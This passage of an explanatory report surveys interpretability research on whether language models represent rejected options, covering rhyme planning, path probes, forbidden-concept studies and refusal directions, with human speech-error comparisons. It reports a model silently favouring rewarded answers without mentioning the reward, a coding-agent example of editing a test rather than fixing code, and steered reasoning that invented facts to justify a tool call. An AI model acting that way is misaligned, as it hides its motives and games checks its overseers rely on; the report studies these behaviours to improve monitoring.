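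The rival account, from Nozari, Dell and Schwartz (2011), doesn't need comprehension for the inner check. If a picture of a cat activates both "cat" and "dog", the speaker selects the more active word. Conflict is high when the gap

gap = (activation of the strongest word) − (activation of the runner-up)

is small. With invented numbers, 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog" leave a gap of 0.7 and little conflict, whereas 0.60 and 0.55 leave a gap of only 0.05. If conflict passes a set level, the system treats the selected word as a probable error. The same calculation then applies to the sounds of the word. This explains how a patient who can't understand speech might still catch errors. The theory assigns the job of assessing conflict to the anterior cingulate cortex, although Roelofs disputes the evidence for that.

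The taboo results are hard to explain by conflict alone. A gap of 0.05 is the same whether the runner-up is harmless or obscene, so something else must make people stricter about obscenities. Speakers might tolerate less conflict when they sense a risk of embarrassment, or, as Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues suggest, the emotional force of a taboo word might raise the conflict. The listening account explains the results more easily, because the check has access to the word and its meaning. An outside observer who could measure only conflict would learn that two words were close, but not whether either was obscene.

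### What would an observer learn from the skin response?

An observer could measure skin response during a SLIP experiment and flag anyone whose response rises on a taboo trial. If Motley and his colleagues are right, many of these flags would mark moments when self-control was working, because the person had partly prepared an obscene phrase, stopped it and said "tool kits" instead.

In a study by Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues, students said the taboo slip on roughly one in every 230 trials designed to produce it. An observer who flagged all of these trials to catch spoken obscenities would raise about 229 false alarms for every correct flag.

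The observer might instead want to catch people who came close to saying an obscenity. To estimate how often that happened, suppose that the word pairs push people equally hard towards taboo and neutral slips. If the students had been no stricter about obscenities than about other mistakes, the taboo rate would then have matched the neutral rate of 0.91%. It was 0.48 percentage points lower, so their extra strictness prevented a slip on about one in 200 taboo trials. (The true number of near misses is probably higher, since speakers catch neutral slips too.) If the skin response rises on a large share of taboo trials, most of the rises must come from people who had registered the obscene phrase but were in little danger of saying it. Motley's comparison shows a difference between the two kinds of trial, but not how many individual trials had a rise.

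A rise also doesn't show that the person wanted to say the word. The experimenter chose the word pairs, and the same phrase would come to mind for many people who read them. At most, the response shows that the phrase has become active and matters to the person in that setting, probably because saying it would be embarrassing. The response might even be strongest in the people who most want to avoid saying the phrase, in which case an observer would suspect them more than somebody who swears freely in front of strangers, who could show little response and make more slips.

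Thieffry and colleagues give more weight to hidden motives, defending Freud's view that slips of the tongue come from a conflict over something the speaker can't fully accept. In their experiment, the 30 students who scored as more defensive on a questionnaire made 26 slips, and the 25 who scored as less defensive made 11. But these totals include neutral slips, and a link between slips and defensiveness doesn't show that anyone wanted to say the particular phrase the experimenter had set up.

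Even saying a forbidden word aloud can be poor evidence that the speaker wanted to say it. Between 20% and 30% of patients at specialist Tourette centres have coprolalia at some point in their lives, meaning that they say obscenities or other inappropriate words without intending to.

A more modest use of the skin response goes back to Carl Jung. Waid and Orne (1982), in *The Physiological Detection of Deception*, describe how in 1906 Jung had patients respond to a list of words and looked for unusually large skin responses. Jung treated the words that produced them as possible areas of conflict to examine further. A large response gave the therapist a reason to ask about something, and the answer still had to come from elsewhere. (Whether people deserve blame for thoughts they reject is a moral question that no measurement of this kind can settle.)

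### Keeping a speech decoder from voicing private words

Skin conductance can't show which word a person has in mind, but electrodes in the brain sometimes can. A speech brain-computer interface turns brain activity into words for people who can no longer speak clearly. Users normally have to try to speak, which is tiring. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, investigated whether such a system could use inner speech instead, and whether it might reveal words the user meant to keep private.

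Four people took part, three with the nerve disease ALS and one who had had a stroke. Each had tiny electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement, including speech. For one participant, a simple classifier correctly identified which of seven words she was imagining herself saying 72.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% for random guessing. When she tried to say the words aloud, it was right 97.9% of the time.

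Three of the participants then imagined whole sentences while a decoder turned them into text in real time. The researchers measured its word error rate, which is

(words inserted + words left out + words replaced) / words in the correct sentence.

With a vocabulary of 50 words, the decoder's word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33% for the three people. Two of them also used a vocabulary of 125,000 words, with error rates from 26% to 54%.

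These participants were imagining sentences on request. To test whether the decoder could also detect unprompted inner speech, the researchers had two people count coloured shapes on a screen, without telling them how to count. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each trial, as they would if the people were counting silently. When participants thought freely about things like a favourite film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The system therefore cannot yet transcribe private thoughts accurately, but it can detect fragments of them. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech recognised inner speech better than chance.

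It leaks because attempted and imagined versions of a word produce similar patterns of brain activity, with the imagined pattern weaker. Kunz and colleagues looked for something else that would separate them. Brain signals drift over a session, so if people attempted words in one block and imagined them in the next, drift alone could make the two look different. The researchers therefore mixed both kinds of trial at random. They averaged the activity over all seven words for each kind and took the difference:

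motor-intent direction = average(attempted) − average(imagined).

Activity along this direction separated attempted from imagined speech in all four people, including one who could move only his eyes. When the researchers removed this activity from the data, a classifier still identified the words about as well but was much worse at telling attempted speech from imagined speech. The brain activity therefore encoded the word partly separately from whether the person was trying to say it.

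For people who use attempted speech, the researchers built a safeguard by training the decoder on examples of inner speech labeled "silence" alongside the usual examples of attempted speech. In tests on recorded data, the new decoder stayed largely silent during inner speech and decoded attempted speech as well as before. The researchers have not yet tested it in live use.

People who use inner speech to communicate need a different safeguard, because blocking all inner speech would also block what they want to say. For them, the decoder stays locked until the user imagines a keyword. In a live test with one participant, the system was right about whether she had imagined the keyword 98.75% of the time, or all but one of 80 trials (uncertainty range 93.2% to almost 100%). This figure measures only how well the system recognises the keyword. Once the decoder is unlocked, a stray thought could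 still reach the output.

Neither safeguard addresses the conflict in the SLIP task. A person reading "tool kits" aloud is trying to speak, so the motor-intent signal would presumably be present whether the correct phrase or the obscene one was more active. To keep the obscenity private, a decoder would have to tell which phrase the speaker meant while both were still active, and Kunz and colleagues didn't test whether one could.

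## Do language models hold several options before they produce one?

Researchers can record every activation in a language model, change one, and rerun the model from the same point to see what it writes, which nobody can do with a human speaker. The best-known experiment of this kind concerns a rhyme.

### "Rabbit" or "habit"

Claude 3.5 Haiku was prompted with the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and fit a story about a carrot. The Anthropic researchers had guessed that the model wrote such lines word by word, without much planning.

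In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found evidence against that guess. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token between the poem's two lines, before the model wrote the second line. The team could change that line's ending by suppressing both features and adding one for "green" from another poem, but only if they intervened at the newline. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the feature for a planned word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time.

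The researchers also suppressed "rabbit" alone, and the model began to build a line that would end in "habit". This suggests that the model had considered "habit" and not merely represented it, because "habit" took over once "rabbit" was gone. The result isn't conclusive, because few words rhyme with "grab it", and a model that had only ever held "rabbit" might also have chosen "habit" when it had to start again. A cleaner test would suppress "habit" alone and check whether "rabbit" becomes more likely.

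Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out another caveat in the original work. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their dictionary of features had gaps, or the model often doesn't plan its rhymes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Its description of the newline's activation mentions a rabbit again and again and offers several ways the line might end, among them "A hopping, hungry rabbit" and "That silly habit". To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the NLA turn both versions back into activations. The difference between the two, Δ, gave them a direction to add to the real activation h at the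 newline:

h_new = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h, and α sets the strength of the edit. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers. The edit worked in roughly half of the trials. In others the line became incoherent, as in "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edit put two rhyming words into one activation, and the completions split evenly between "mouse" and "house", as we would expect if an activation can carry two endings and a later step settles which one the model writes. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit may have made the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had planned, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. A stricter test failed on Opus 4.6. Fully replacing the newline's activation with the one rebuilt from the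 edited description didn't change the rhyme, although the same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in 3.5 Haiku. In Opus the plan may be spread over several tokens, or may matter most at a layer the NLA doesn't read.

Smaller models may not plan rhymes this way. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the second rhyme word, and the probes did much better on activations from the end of the first line and the newline than on those from the second line. The signal at the newline emerged only as models got larger. The paper calls these representations "planning-compatible", which is suitably cautious because the sound of the first line already narrows down the rhyme, and a probe could use that before the model had picked a word.

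*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a circuit in larger open models that acts later, around halfway through the second line. Features that mark the approaching end of the line make the model attend back to the end of the first line, which activates features such as "rhymes with -ayed". Such a model carries a sound through the line and doesn't need to hold "rabbit" and "habit" as rival words. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can study such planning with much simpler tools than feature dictionaries, and they changed models' rhymes by steering.

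Jacopin looked for a plan at the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and didn't find one. Adding a rhyme word there made it the first word of the line in 703 of 720 sampled lines but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Because that test depends on having found the right features, Jacopin also ran one without features, replacing the newline's activation at every layer with the one from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when the newline was left alone. Jacopin presents this as a limit on how far the Claude result extends rather than a refutation of it.

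### An odd number or a rewarded one

The odd-number request comes closer to a choice between right and wrong. The NLA described Opus 4.6 as weighing both odd and even replies. The user asks for an odd number, and the model always gives one unless it has a hint that even numbers earn a reward. With that hint, it almost always gives an even number and never mentions the reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested part of the NLA's account. They changed "reward" to "penalty" throughout the description at the last character of the hint, and pushed the activation in the corresponding direction. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a push in a random direction, and it still always answered with a number. This is better evidence than the mouse experiment, because the edit didn't favour the word "odd" or any particular number. The description had evidently captured something about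 the reward that the model was using.

The experiment shows that information about the reward affects the answer, but not that the model weighed both replies. The researchers didn't strengthen or weaken the odd reply itself to see whether that changed the likelihood of the even one, so the claim that the two competed depends on the NLA's wording, and NLAs sometimes produce false statements. The behaviour is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the hint changes how often the model gives even numbers, and the researchers had trouble reproducing the result through Anthropic's public interface.

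### Two correct routes and a decoy

Both of these cases rest on a few prompts. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured the same thing over a large set of puzzles with known answers. Each puzzle lists, in random order, the connections in a small network of numbered points, and the model has to write a route from point 1 to point 2. Every puzzle has two correct routes, such as 1–11–8–2 and 1–17–13–2, and an incorrect decoy. These three routes share no points that could make one look like another.

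They then asked whether the model's activations, before it wrote anything, contained information about the correct route it was not going to write. One encoder compressed all the activations over the prompt into a single code, H. Another did the same for routes. The mutual information between two codes X and Y is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ],

summed over all pairs of values. It is zero when knowing one code says nothing about the other, and it grows as each makes the other easier to guess. The measure of interest is

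ratio = I(H; unused correct route) / I(H; decoy route).

If the model had worked out only the route it went on to write, the unused correct route should leave no more trace than the decoy, and the ratio should be about 1. The researchers counted only puzzles the model solved. They trained some models to predict the next token, as is usual, and others to predict several tokens ahead.

| Routes | Training | Ratio | Puzzles solved |
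|---|---|---|---|
| Short (4 points) | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short (4 points) | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long (6 points) | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long (6 points) | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the activations carried information about the unused route. They carried a good deal of it on short routes and much less on long ones. On the long routes, the models that solved more puzzles also had higher ratios.

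These are small models, built to the design of GPT-3 Small, and the researchers trained them on this specific task, which may matter more than their size. If the training answers included both kinds of correct route, a model that predicts the next token well must give a high probability to the first step of each, and training would lead it to represent both routes. Such a model need not suppress the route it doesn't write, so there is no reason to call that route rejected rather than unchosen.

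Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also warn against reading mutual information as a direct measure of planning. A model could mark every point that lies on some route to the goal without comparing two complete routes. The method also averages over many puzzles, so it can't show whether the model was considering a second route in a particular case, which a monitor would need to detect.

### A path that a probe couldn't find

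Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for an untaken path in a general-purpose model, Google's Gemma-4-31B. The model read the rules of a small network with two branches and answered with one letter, A or B, to name the branch with the better reward. In a preliminary check, it chose correctly in all 60 of the easiest networks and in 48 of 60 at the depth used in the main test.

A probe read the model's activation just before the answer and predicted which of six labels marked the point two steps along the branch that the model would not choose. The networks came in pairs with the same best choice but a different unchosen branch, and a pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both. Random guessing would score 1/36, or about 0.028. Sion fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it once, on 293 held-out pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven simple features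 of the text and the model's answer, but no activations, scored 0.195.

On its face, that is strong evidence that the model doesn't represent the path it doesn't take. Sion then checked whether the probe could find things it should find, and it couldn't identify even the first point on the branch the model chose. The probe failed because the labels were arbitrary names, and it compared the activation with a fixed vector for each name that had nothing to do with the network in the prompt.

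When Sion instead represented each label by the model's activation at the place where it read that label, the scores rose to as much as 0.82 on single networks and about 0.69 on pairs. This didn't settle the question either, because each network had only two points at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A decoder that finds the chosen point can identify the other by elimination, and a control that did this scored 0.818 on pairs, compared with 0.688 for the probe. The same problem arises when monitoring an agent with two options. If a coding agent can only repair the program or edit the test, a probe that detects "will repair the program" can be relabelled as a detector of the unchosen test edit, even though it uses no information about that edit.

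Sion's last design prevents a decoder from finding the answer by elimination. The unchosen branch now forks, with one fork leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired network swaps these two outcomes. The model's choice, the chosen branch and the list of labels stay the same. Sion also placed the changed rules after the labels, so that the label activations were bit-for-bit identical. A decoder that uses only the labels and the model's choice must therefore give the same answer for both networks, and can't score above 0.5.

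This time the probe passed its checks. It picked out a point on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy and identified how that branch continued with 0.756 accuracy. For the unchosen branch, its accuracy was 0.521, not distinguishable from guessing (p = 0.18).

Sion hypothesizes that the model keeps track of the path it takes and neglects the other. This is only a hypothesis because the two measurements used different sets of networks under different conditions. Another result complicates it. When the changed rules came before the labels, so that the label activations could reflect them, accuracy on the unchosen branch rose to 0.703. A decoder that used the label activations alone reached only 0.445, so the probe apparently needed both these and the activation before the answer. The model therefore holds some information about the untaken path, but a probe may need activations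 from earlier tokens to find it.

In Sion's diagnostics, a linear decoder could read the difference in reward between the two branches from the activations quite accurately (about 0.93). To represent that difference, the model needs to have linked each branch to its reward, but it doesn't need to keep every intermediate point on the losing branch. A probe that looks for those points could therefore miss an option that the model had evaluated and found worse.

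Sion separates three claims that people often run together. The content claim is that the activations contain information about a possible future. The computation claim is that the model built or worked on that information while making its decision, instead of just carrying it over from the prompt. The causal guidance claim is that the information affected the choice. Evidence for one claim doesn't establish the others. In the rhyme experiment, the active "habit" feature is evidence of content, but only the suppression and injection experiments showed guidance. Sion's own experiments address only content. This report calls an option "represented" if the activations contain information about it, and "considered" if that information affected the choice.

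Failed probes need to be interpreted as carefully as successful ones. A probe may be too weak, as Sion's first probe was, or it may look at the wrong token or layer. The sample may also be too small to detect the effect. If the true accuracy in the last experiment were 0.52, a fresh test with 600 families of networks would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting it, so Sion decided not to run one. Similarly, when a monitor detects nothing, its operator can conclude little unless the monitor reliably catches similar cases in which the answer is known.

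### When does one option win?

Even if a model holds several options at first, one may become more likely than the others long before the model answers. This is easiest to study in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer or act.

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, two sets of requests along with a list of tools, and recorded whether the model called a tool. A probe that read the activations just before the first word of reasoning predicted this decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both sets. The score dipped about 5% of the way into the reasoning and was close to perfect by the end. The early prediction matched the late one more than 80% of the time, so in some cases the model reached a different decision from the one it seemed to be heading toward before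 it began reasoning.

A probe could make an accurate early prediction before the model has decided. Many of the requests came with no suitable tool, so a probe could do well just by detecting whether a tool fits the request. That is a fact about the prompt, which the model may not yet have used.

To test for more than this, the researchers took the average activation before tool calls, subtracted the average before other responses, and pushed the model's activations along the resulting direction. At the highest strength, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the requests and whether the push was toward or away from a tool call. Pushing along a direction from an unrelated task reversed none. When a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the model normally explained that it couldn't play music. After the push, it set the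 volume to 100. For one set of requests, two AI judges compared Qwen's reasoning with and without the push in cases where the push had made it call a tool. They agreed on 58 cases, and in 53 of these they judged that the reasoning contained invented facts or assumptions to justify the call.

This shows that the direction can drive the decision, but not quite that the decision was in place before the reasoning began, because the researchers kept pushing the model along that direction while it wrote.

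Models seem to settle on an option earlier when the question is easier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, and trained a probe to estimate the probability of each of the four answers at every stage of the reasoning. Ordinary probes, which read one token at a time, performed near chance, so the researchers used one that combines activations from all the tokens so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often predict the final answer almost at once, well before a separate model could infer it from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started much lower and improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

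In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. The text of these responses still appeared to consider each answer, though it contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and reversals per step as the other responses (0.020 against 0.045). So a model may discuss four answers in its chain of thought even when it was never likely to give three of them.

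The opposite also happens. One question asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first leaned towards the answer that was right for Python 2, and its confidence grew as the reasoning went through the choices. When the difference between the versions came up in the reasoning, the probe switched to another answer. This is about as close as these studies come to observing a model reject an option as it happens.

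When the probe behind any of these curves gives 60% to one answer and 40% to another, the model may hold both, or it may hold only one and the probe may be unable to tell which. The brain recordings had the same problem with "tea" and "coffee". A well-calibrated probe doesn't solve it, since calibration only means that answers given 60% are right about 60% of the time.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, get round this by using the model's own probabilities. At each point in a response, they calculate how likely the model would be to continue with "yes" and with "no", counting a fixed set of phrasings for each, and take

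δ = log P(yes) − log P(no).

A positive δ favours "yes". The model counts as committed at the first point where δ favours the eventual answer by at least 2 and after which δ does not change sign before the answer appears. A δ of 2 corresponds to odds of about 88 to 12.

Qwen3-4B answered questions such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and had to write several lines of working before giving its verdict. On average, the model committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before that answer could be read in the text, depending on the version of the task. In a version that asked which of two sums was larger, the model was right only 84% of the time, but δ just before the verdict always agreed with what the model then wrote, so δ measures what the model will say, whether or not it is true.

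"Commitment" is a strong word for odds of 88 to 12. If the model had to give its verdict at that moment, with ordinary random sampling, about one run in eight would go the other way. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by always taking the most probable token. Their definition also can't be confirmed until the answer has appeared, because δ could still switch sides before then. However, they report that detectors calibrated in advance can work during a run in simple settings. When they steered the activations, δ moved a little, but the final answers didn't reliably change.

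These results show that the timing of a monitor's readings matters. On an easy question, the model may have rejected an alternative before writing the first word of the reasoning that mentions it. If the question is hard, the model may still output an alternative that appears early in its activations.

### How far does the human comparison go?

A listener who hears "bugs" briefly has two meanings active, and Claude has features for two rhymes active at the newline. In both cases, the alternative comes from ordinary knowledge of the language, and the output doesn't reveal it. "Habit" is also rather like "sofa" in the furniture experiment, because each was a suitable word that was partly prepared and then passed over for another.

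The comparison is weaker for how the alternative loses out. In Swinney's experiments, the irrelevant meaning soon lost its advantage. A model's layers, as Sion notes, are successive transformations of the same information, and the model runs through all of them for every token before starting again at the bottom for the next. An option that can be read in the middle layers but not in the last ones has therefore not necessarily faded over time, as the irrelevant meaning did. The last layers mostly serve to produce the next token, so if "habit" is missing from them at the newline, the reason may simply be that the next word is "His".

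A language model's final selection also happens outside the network, in the decoder, whereas a speaker settles on "couch" with the same brain that activated "sofa". If two tokens have equal probability, the activations won't explain why the decoder picked one over the other. In longer outputs, selection and computation are harder to separate, because each token drawn affects what the network computes next. Once the couplet has reached "like a starving", almost no word but "rabbit" fits, and a few earlier draws may have helped cause that.

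The last difference is that a listener who has dropped the microphone meaning of "bugs" has to retrieve it again to use it, while a model can pick up a losing option many words later. The activations at earlier tokens remain available as long as the text stays in the model's context, and later tokens can attend to them directly. The rhyming circuit uses activations from the end of the previous line in this way. Opus 4.6 did the same when it used the answer it had computed while reading the question instead of the rigged calculator's result.

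However, later tokens can't change the activations at the newline. A monitor that checks them again after the poem is finished will find "habit" there as strongly as before, even though the line ended in "rabbit". If the model ruled out "habit" after the newline, the evidence will be in the activations of the tokens that follow.

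## What becomes of a harmful option that a model withholds?

"Habit" would have been an acceptable rhyme, and nothing in the prompt counted against it. But operators want monitors for options that a user has forbidden or that training has taught the model to refuse. A model that withholds such an option has usually represented something about it, and may need to do so in order to withhold it.

### Told not to mention a white bear

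In 1987 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people not to think of a white bear, and the instruction made the thought harder to avoid. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in language models. They chose 17 kinds of concept, including weapons, self-harm, fraud and white bears, and wrote prompts describing scenes where each might come up.

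Each prompt had five versions. For "Describe an arctic environment", one version added nothing and another added "Include white bear in the description". A third added a direct ban, "Do not mention white bear", and a fourth added an indirect ban, telling the model not to allude to a large white mammal living in the Arctic. The fifth added an unrelated ban, "Do not mention flowers".

The researchers trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences that contained the concept and similar sentences that didn't, such as one about an unnamed large animal moving through snow. The table gives the average probe scores, from 0 to 1, at the layer where the direct ban differed most from no addition.

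| Activations the probe read | Layer | No addition | Direct ban | Request to include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 3 | 0.389 | 0.667 | 0.366 |
| All tokens, averaged | 1 | 0.160 | 0.792 | 0.761 |
| Tokens for the concept | 4 | 0.073 | 0.883 | 0.873 |

Overall, Ramnauth and Scassellati found that the concept was far easier to read when the prompt banned it than when the prompt left it out, and somewhat easier still when the prompt asked for it. They found the same order in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B-IT, using the indirect ban. They don't claim the strong form of the white-bear effect, in which banning a concept would make it more prominent than asking for it.

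The last-token result looks like an exception. At layer 3, the ban scored 0.278 higher than no addition and 0.301 higher than the request to include the bear. The request thus scored slightly below no addition, which is odd for a probe meant to detect white bears. The wording may explain this, because the ban ends with the bear's name, whereas the request ends with "in the description". In early layers, a token's activation mostly reflects the token itself and its close neighbours, so the peak could depend on how near the name is to the end of the prompt. In deeper layers, the ban's last-token advantage shrank while the request's score stayed high. The researchers suggest that later layers may weaken the concept as the model prepares an answer that complies with the ban.

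### Is it the ban or just the mention?

A prompt that forbids a concept by name contains that name, so a probe may simply be detecting the word. The study's results support this objection. At layer 0, before the network has done any computation on the tokens, probes that read the concept's own tokens already scored 0.802 for both the ban and the request. From layer 8 onwards, the ban scored only 0.02 to 0.07 lower than the request. A monitor using such a probe would hardly distinguish an instruction to include something from an instruction to leave it out.

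The indirect ban was meant to answer the objection, and it partly does. The probes still scored high when the prompt didn't contain the name, so they weren't only detecting the words "white bear". However, "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" is close to a definition of a polar bear, so the prompt still introduces the concept. A fairer control would compare that ban with a request to include the same large white mammal, but the study doesn't include one. This also weakens the ordering in the three models, because it compares a ban that describes the concept with a request that names it, so some of the gap may come from the naming.

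Ramnauth and Scassellati also asked whether the forbidden concept affected what the model wrote. They measured how similar each output was in meaning to the concept and how often the outputs named it.

| Version | Outputs that name the concept | Average similarity to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 10.0% | 0.275 |
| Request to include | 48.3% | 0.395 |
| Direct ban | 0% | 0.284 |
| Indirect ban | 0% | 0.282 |
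| Unrelated ban | 12.3% | 0.299 |

In matched comparisons, directly banning a concept made outputs 0.012 more similar to it than adding nothing did, an effect the researchers call leakage. For example, when the model had to avoid the topic of self-harm, it often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead.

But the unrelated ban had a larger effect. When told not to mention flowers, a model wrote arctic scenes that were closer to "white bear", by 0.0115 on average, than the scenes it wrote when told not to mention white bears. Some of the flower-ban outputs name the bear, which raises their score, but the outputs with no addition name it almost as often and score the lowest of all. So the leakage may come from adding any ban, and the experiment doesn't show that banning a concept makes that particular concept leak into the text. The zeros in the table also don't show that the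 model always obeyed, because the researchers excluded outputs that broke a ban. Only 375 of the 408 direct-ban outputs remain, so the model may have named the concept about 8% of the time.

Anthropic's work with the J-lens includes the comparison that this study lacks. Claude copied out an unrelated sentence under prompts that either mentioned a concept with no instruction, told the model not to think about it, or described it as irrelevant to the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the concept appeared in the lens about as often with "do not think about" as with a bare mention, and much less often when the prompt called it irrelevant. So the prohibition itself seems to have little effect in either direction, although a differently worded instruction can make the concept appear less often.

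Other experiments on Claude measured how closely each activation matched a vector for a concept, such as aquariums. The match was only slightly above zero with the instruction "don't think about aquariums", far lower than with "think about aquariums". A later replication found the same gap in 14 open models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, and no clear trend with size. Since even a model with 300 million parameters shows the gap, it probably doesn't require sophisticated self-control. A simple mechanism that marks some words as worth attending to might be enough.

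The two methods give different estimates of how much of a forbidden concept remains, probably because they count differently. The J-lens researchers counted a trial if the concept topped the list at any token in any layer, so one brief appearance was enough. The other experiments averaged over all the tokens, so a brief appearance barely changed the result. Anyone building a monitor must also choose between these measures, because one that uses the highest reading in a session will flag many more forbidden concepts than one that uses the average.

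### Representing a word in order to avoid it

A banned concept in the activations might be left over from reading the prompt, make the model more likely to output the forbidden word, or help the model avoid it.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found signs that models both suppress and promote a word they are told not to mention. They gave nine open models 5,000 prompts containing "do not mention" and a word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after a long stretch of text. This can't be attributed to the ban, since any recently mentioned word tends to be more probable. Disabling the models' attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention) one at a time was more informative. About 30% of the heads had been making the forbidden word less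 likely and 27% more likely, while the rest made little difference. Some parts of a model can therefore lower a word's probability while others raise it in the same pass.

Anthropic's researchers tested more directly whether avoidance depends on the representation. They wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked Claude to name either the country described or a different one. For the 63 items that Claude handled well on both tasks, they removed the pattern for the implied concept (here, "France") from the model's activations.

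The researchers tested two bands of layers. Removing the pattern for "France" from the later band made Claude less likely to answer "France" whichever question it had to answer, as if the pattern there represented an intention to say the word. Removing it from the earlier band hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but when the task was to avoid France, Claude gave the forbidden answer about five times as often. The starting rate was low because the researchers had kept only items where the probability of that mistake was at most 15%. Removing the pattern for another item of the same kind, such as a different country, had a much smaller effect.

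This is good evidence of rejection in the sense used here, because the model used information about France to make "France" less likely. The objection about wording doesn't apply, since the prompt never named the country. A monitor that flagged "France" in those earlier layers would be detecting part of the mechanism that kept the word out of the answer.

### A refusal depends on detecting harm

Refusing a request, like avoiding a word, requires a model to represent something about what it withholds. If requests for help with a bomb and with a cake produced identical activations, the model would have to give both the same reply. A model that refuses one and answers the other must therefore represent some difference between them. That difference might be harmfulness or a cruder cue, such as an alarming word. Reliance on crude cues would explain why models sometimes refuse harmless requests.

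However, a model can refuse a request without representing the answer it withholds. For example, it can decline to explain how a weapon works without having worked out any of the explanation. A high reading for "harmful" during a refusal is therefore evidence about the request, but it doesn't show whether the model ever considered complying.

Later research found more structure in refusal than early work had suggested. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that strengthening or weakening one direction in the activations could largely control whether chat models refused. Many people then took a high reading along that direction to mean that the model had recognised harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of steering as a coarse control that hides the additional structure.

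In *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues used a model's mistakes to distinguish how it represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. They compared harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered with harmful ones that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled the harmful requests it refused. A few tokens later, after the formatting markers that end the prompt, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no overlap.

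To check that these directions had different effects, they told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" if it could not. The model normally answered "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction did not.

One reader objected that a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question, so a direction that merely produces "No" may not represent refusal. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may indeed be shallow and mainly promote words that models use when refusing. Either way, the direction doesn't measure the model's assessment of how harmful the request is.

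Newer studies support the separation between detecting harm and refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examined a model that handles English and several Indian languages. The model's internal representations of harmful and harmless requests differed most in the middle layers, though only slightly. The change that accompanied refusal grew through the later layers and stayed nearly perpendicular to the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests. Such a model could detect harm about equally well in two languages and still refuse less reliably in one.

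*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) tested which information affects a model's refusals by swapping larger and larger parts of the moral information in the activations of the open model OLMo, using 42 pairs of matched requests. As the swaps grew, the model's moral judgments followed them more closely, but its refusals followed no more closely than when only a single direction for harm was swapped. This suggests that much of what OLMo represents about right and wrong plays no part in its refusals. Llama-3.1-8B seemed to use a wider range of moral content.

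Access to tools also changes how a model's representation of harm relates to its refusals. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models with tools still represented harmfulness but had a different threshold for refusing, and small changes to the input or the activations could more easily change the decision. Much of the shift appeared as soon as a tool was available, before the model was told to use it. An operator who knows what harm reading usually precedes a refusal in ordinary chats therefore can't assume that the same reading predicts refusal in a coding agent.

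### More of a risky feature, less of the risky act

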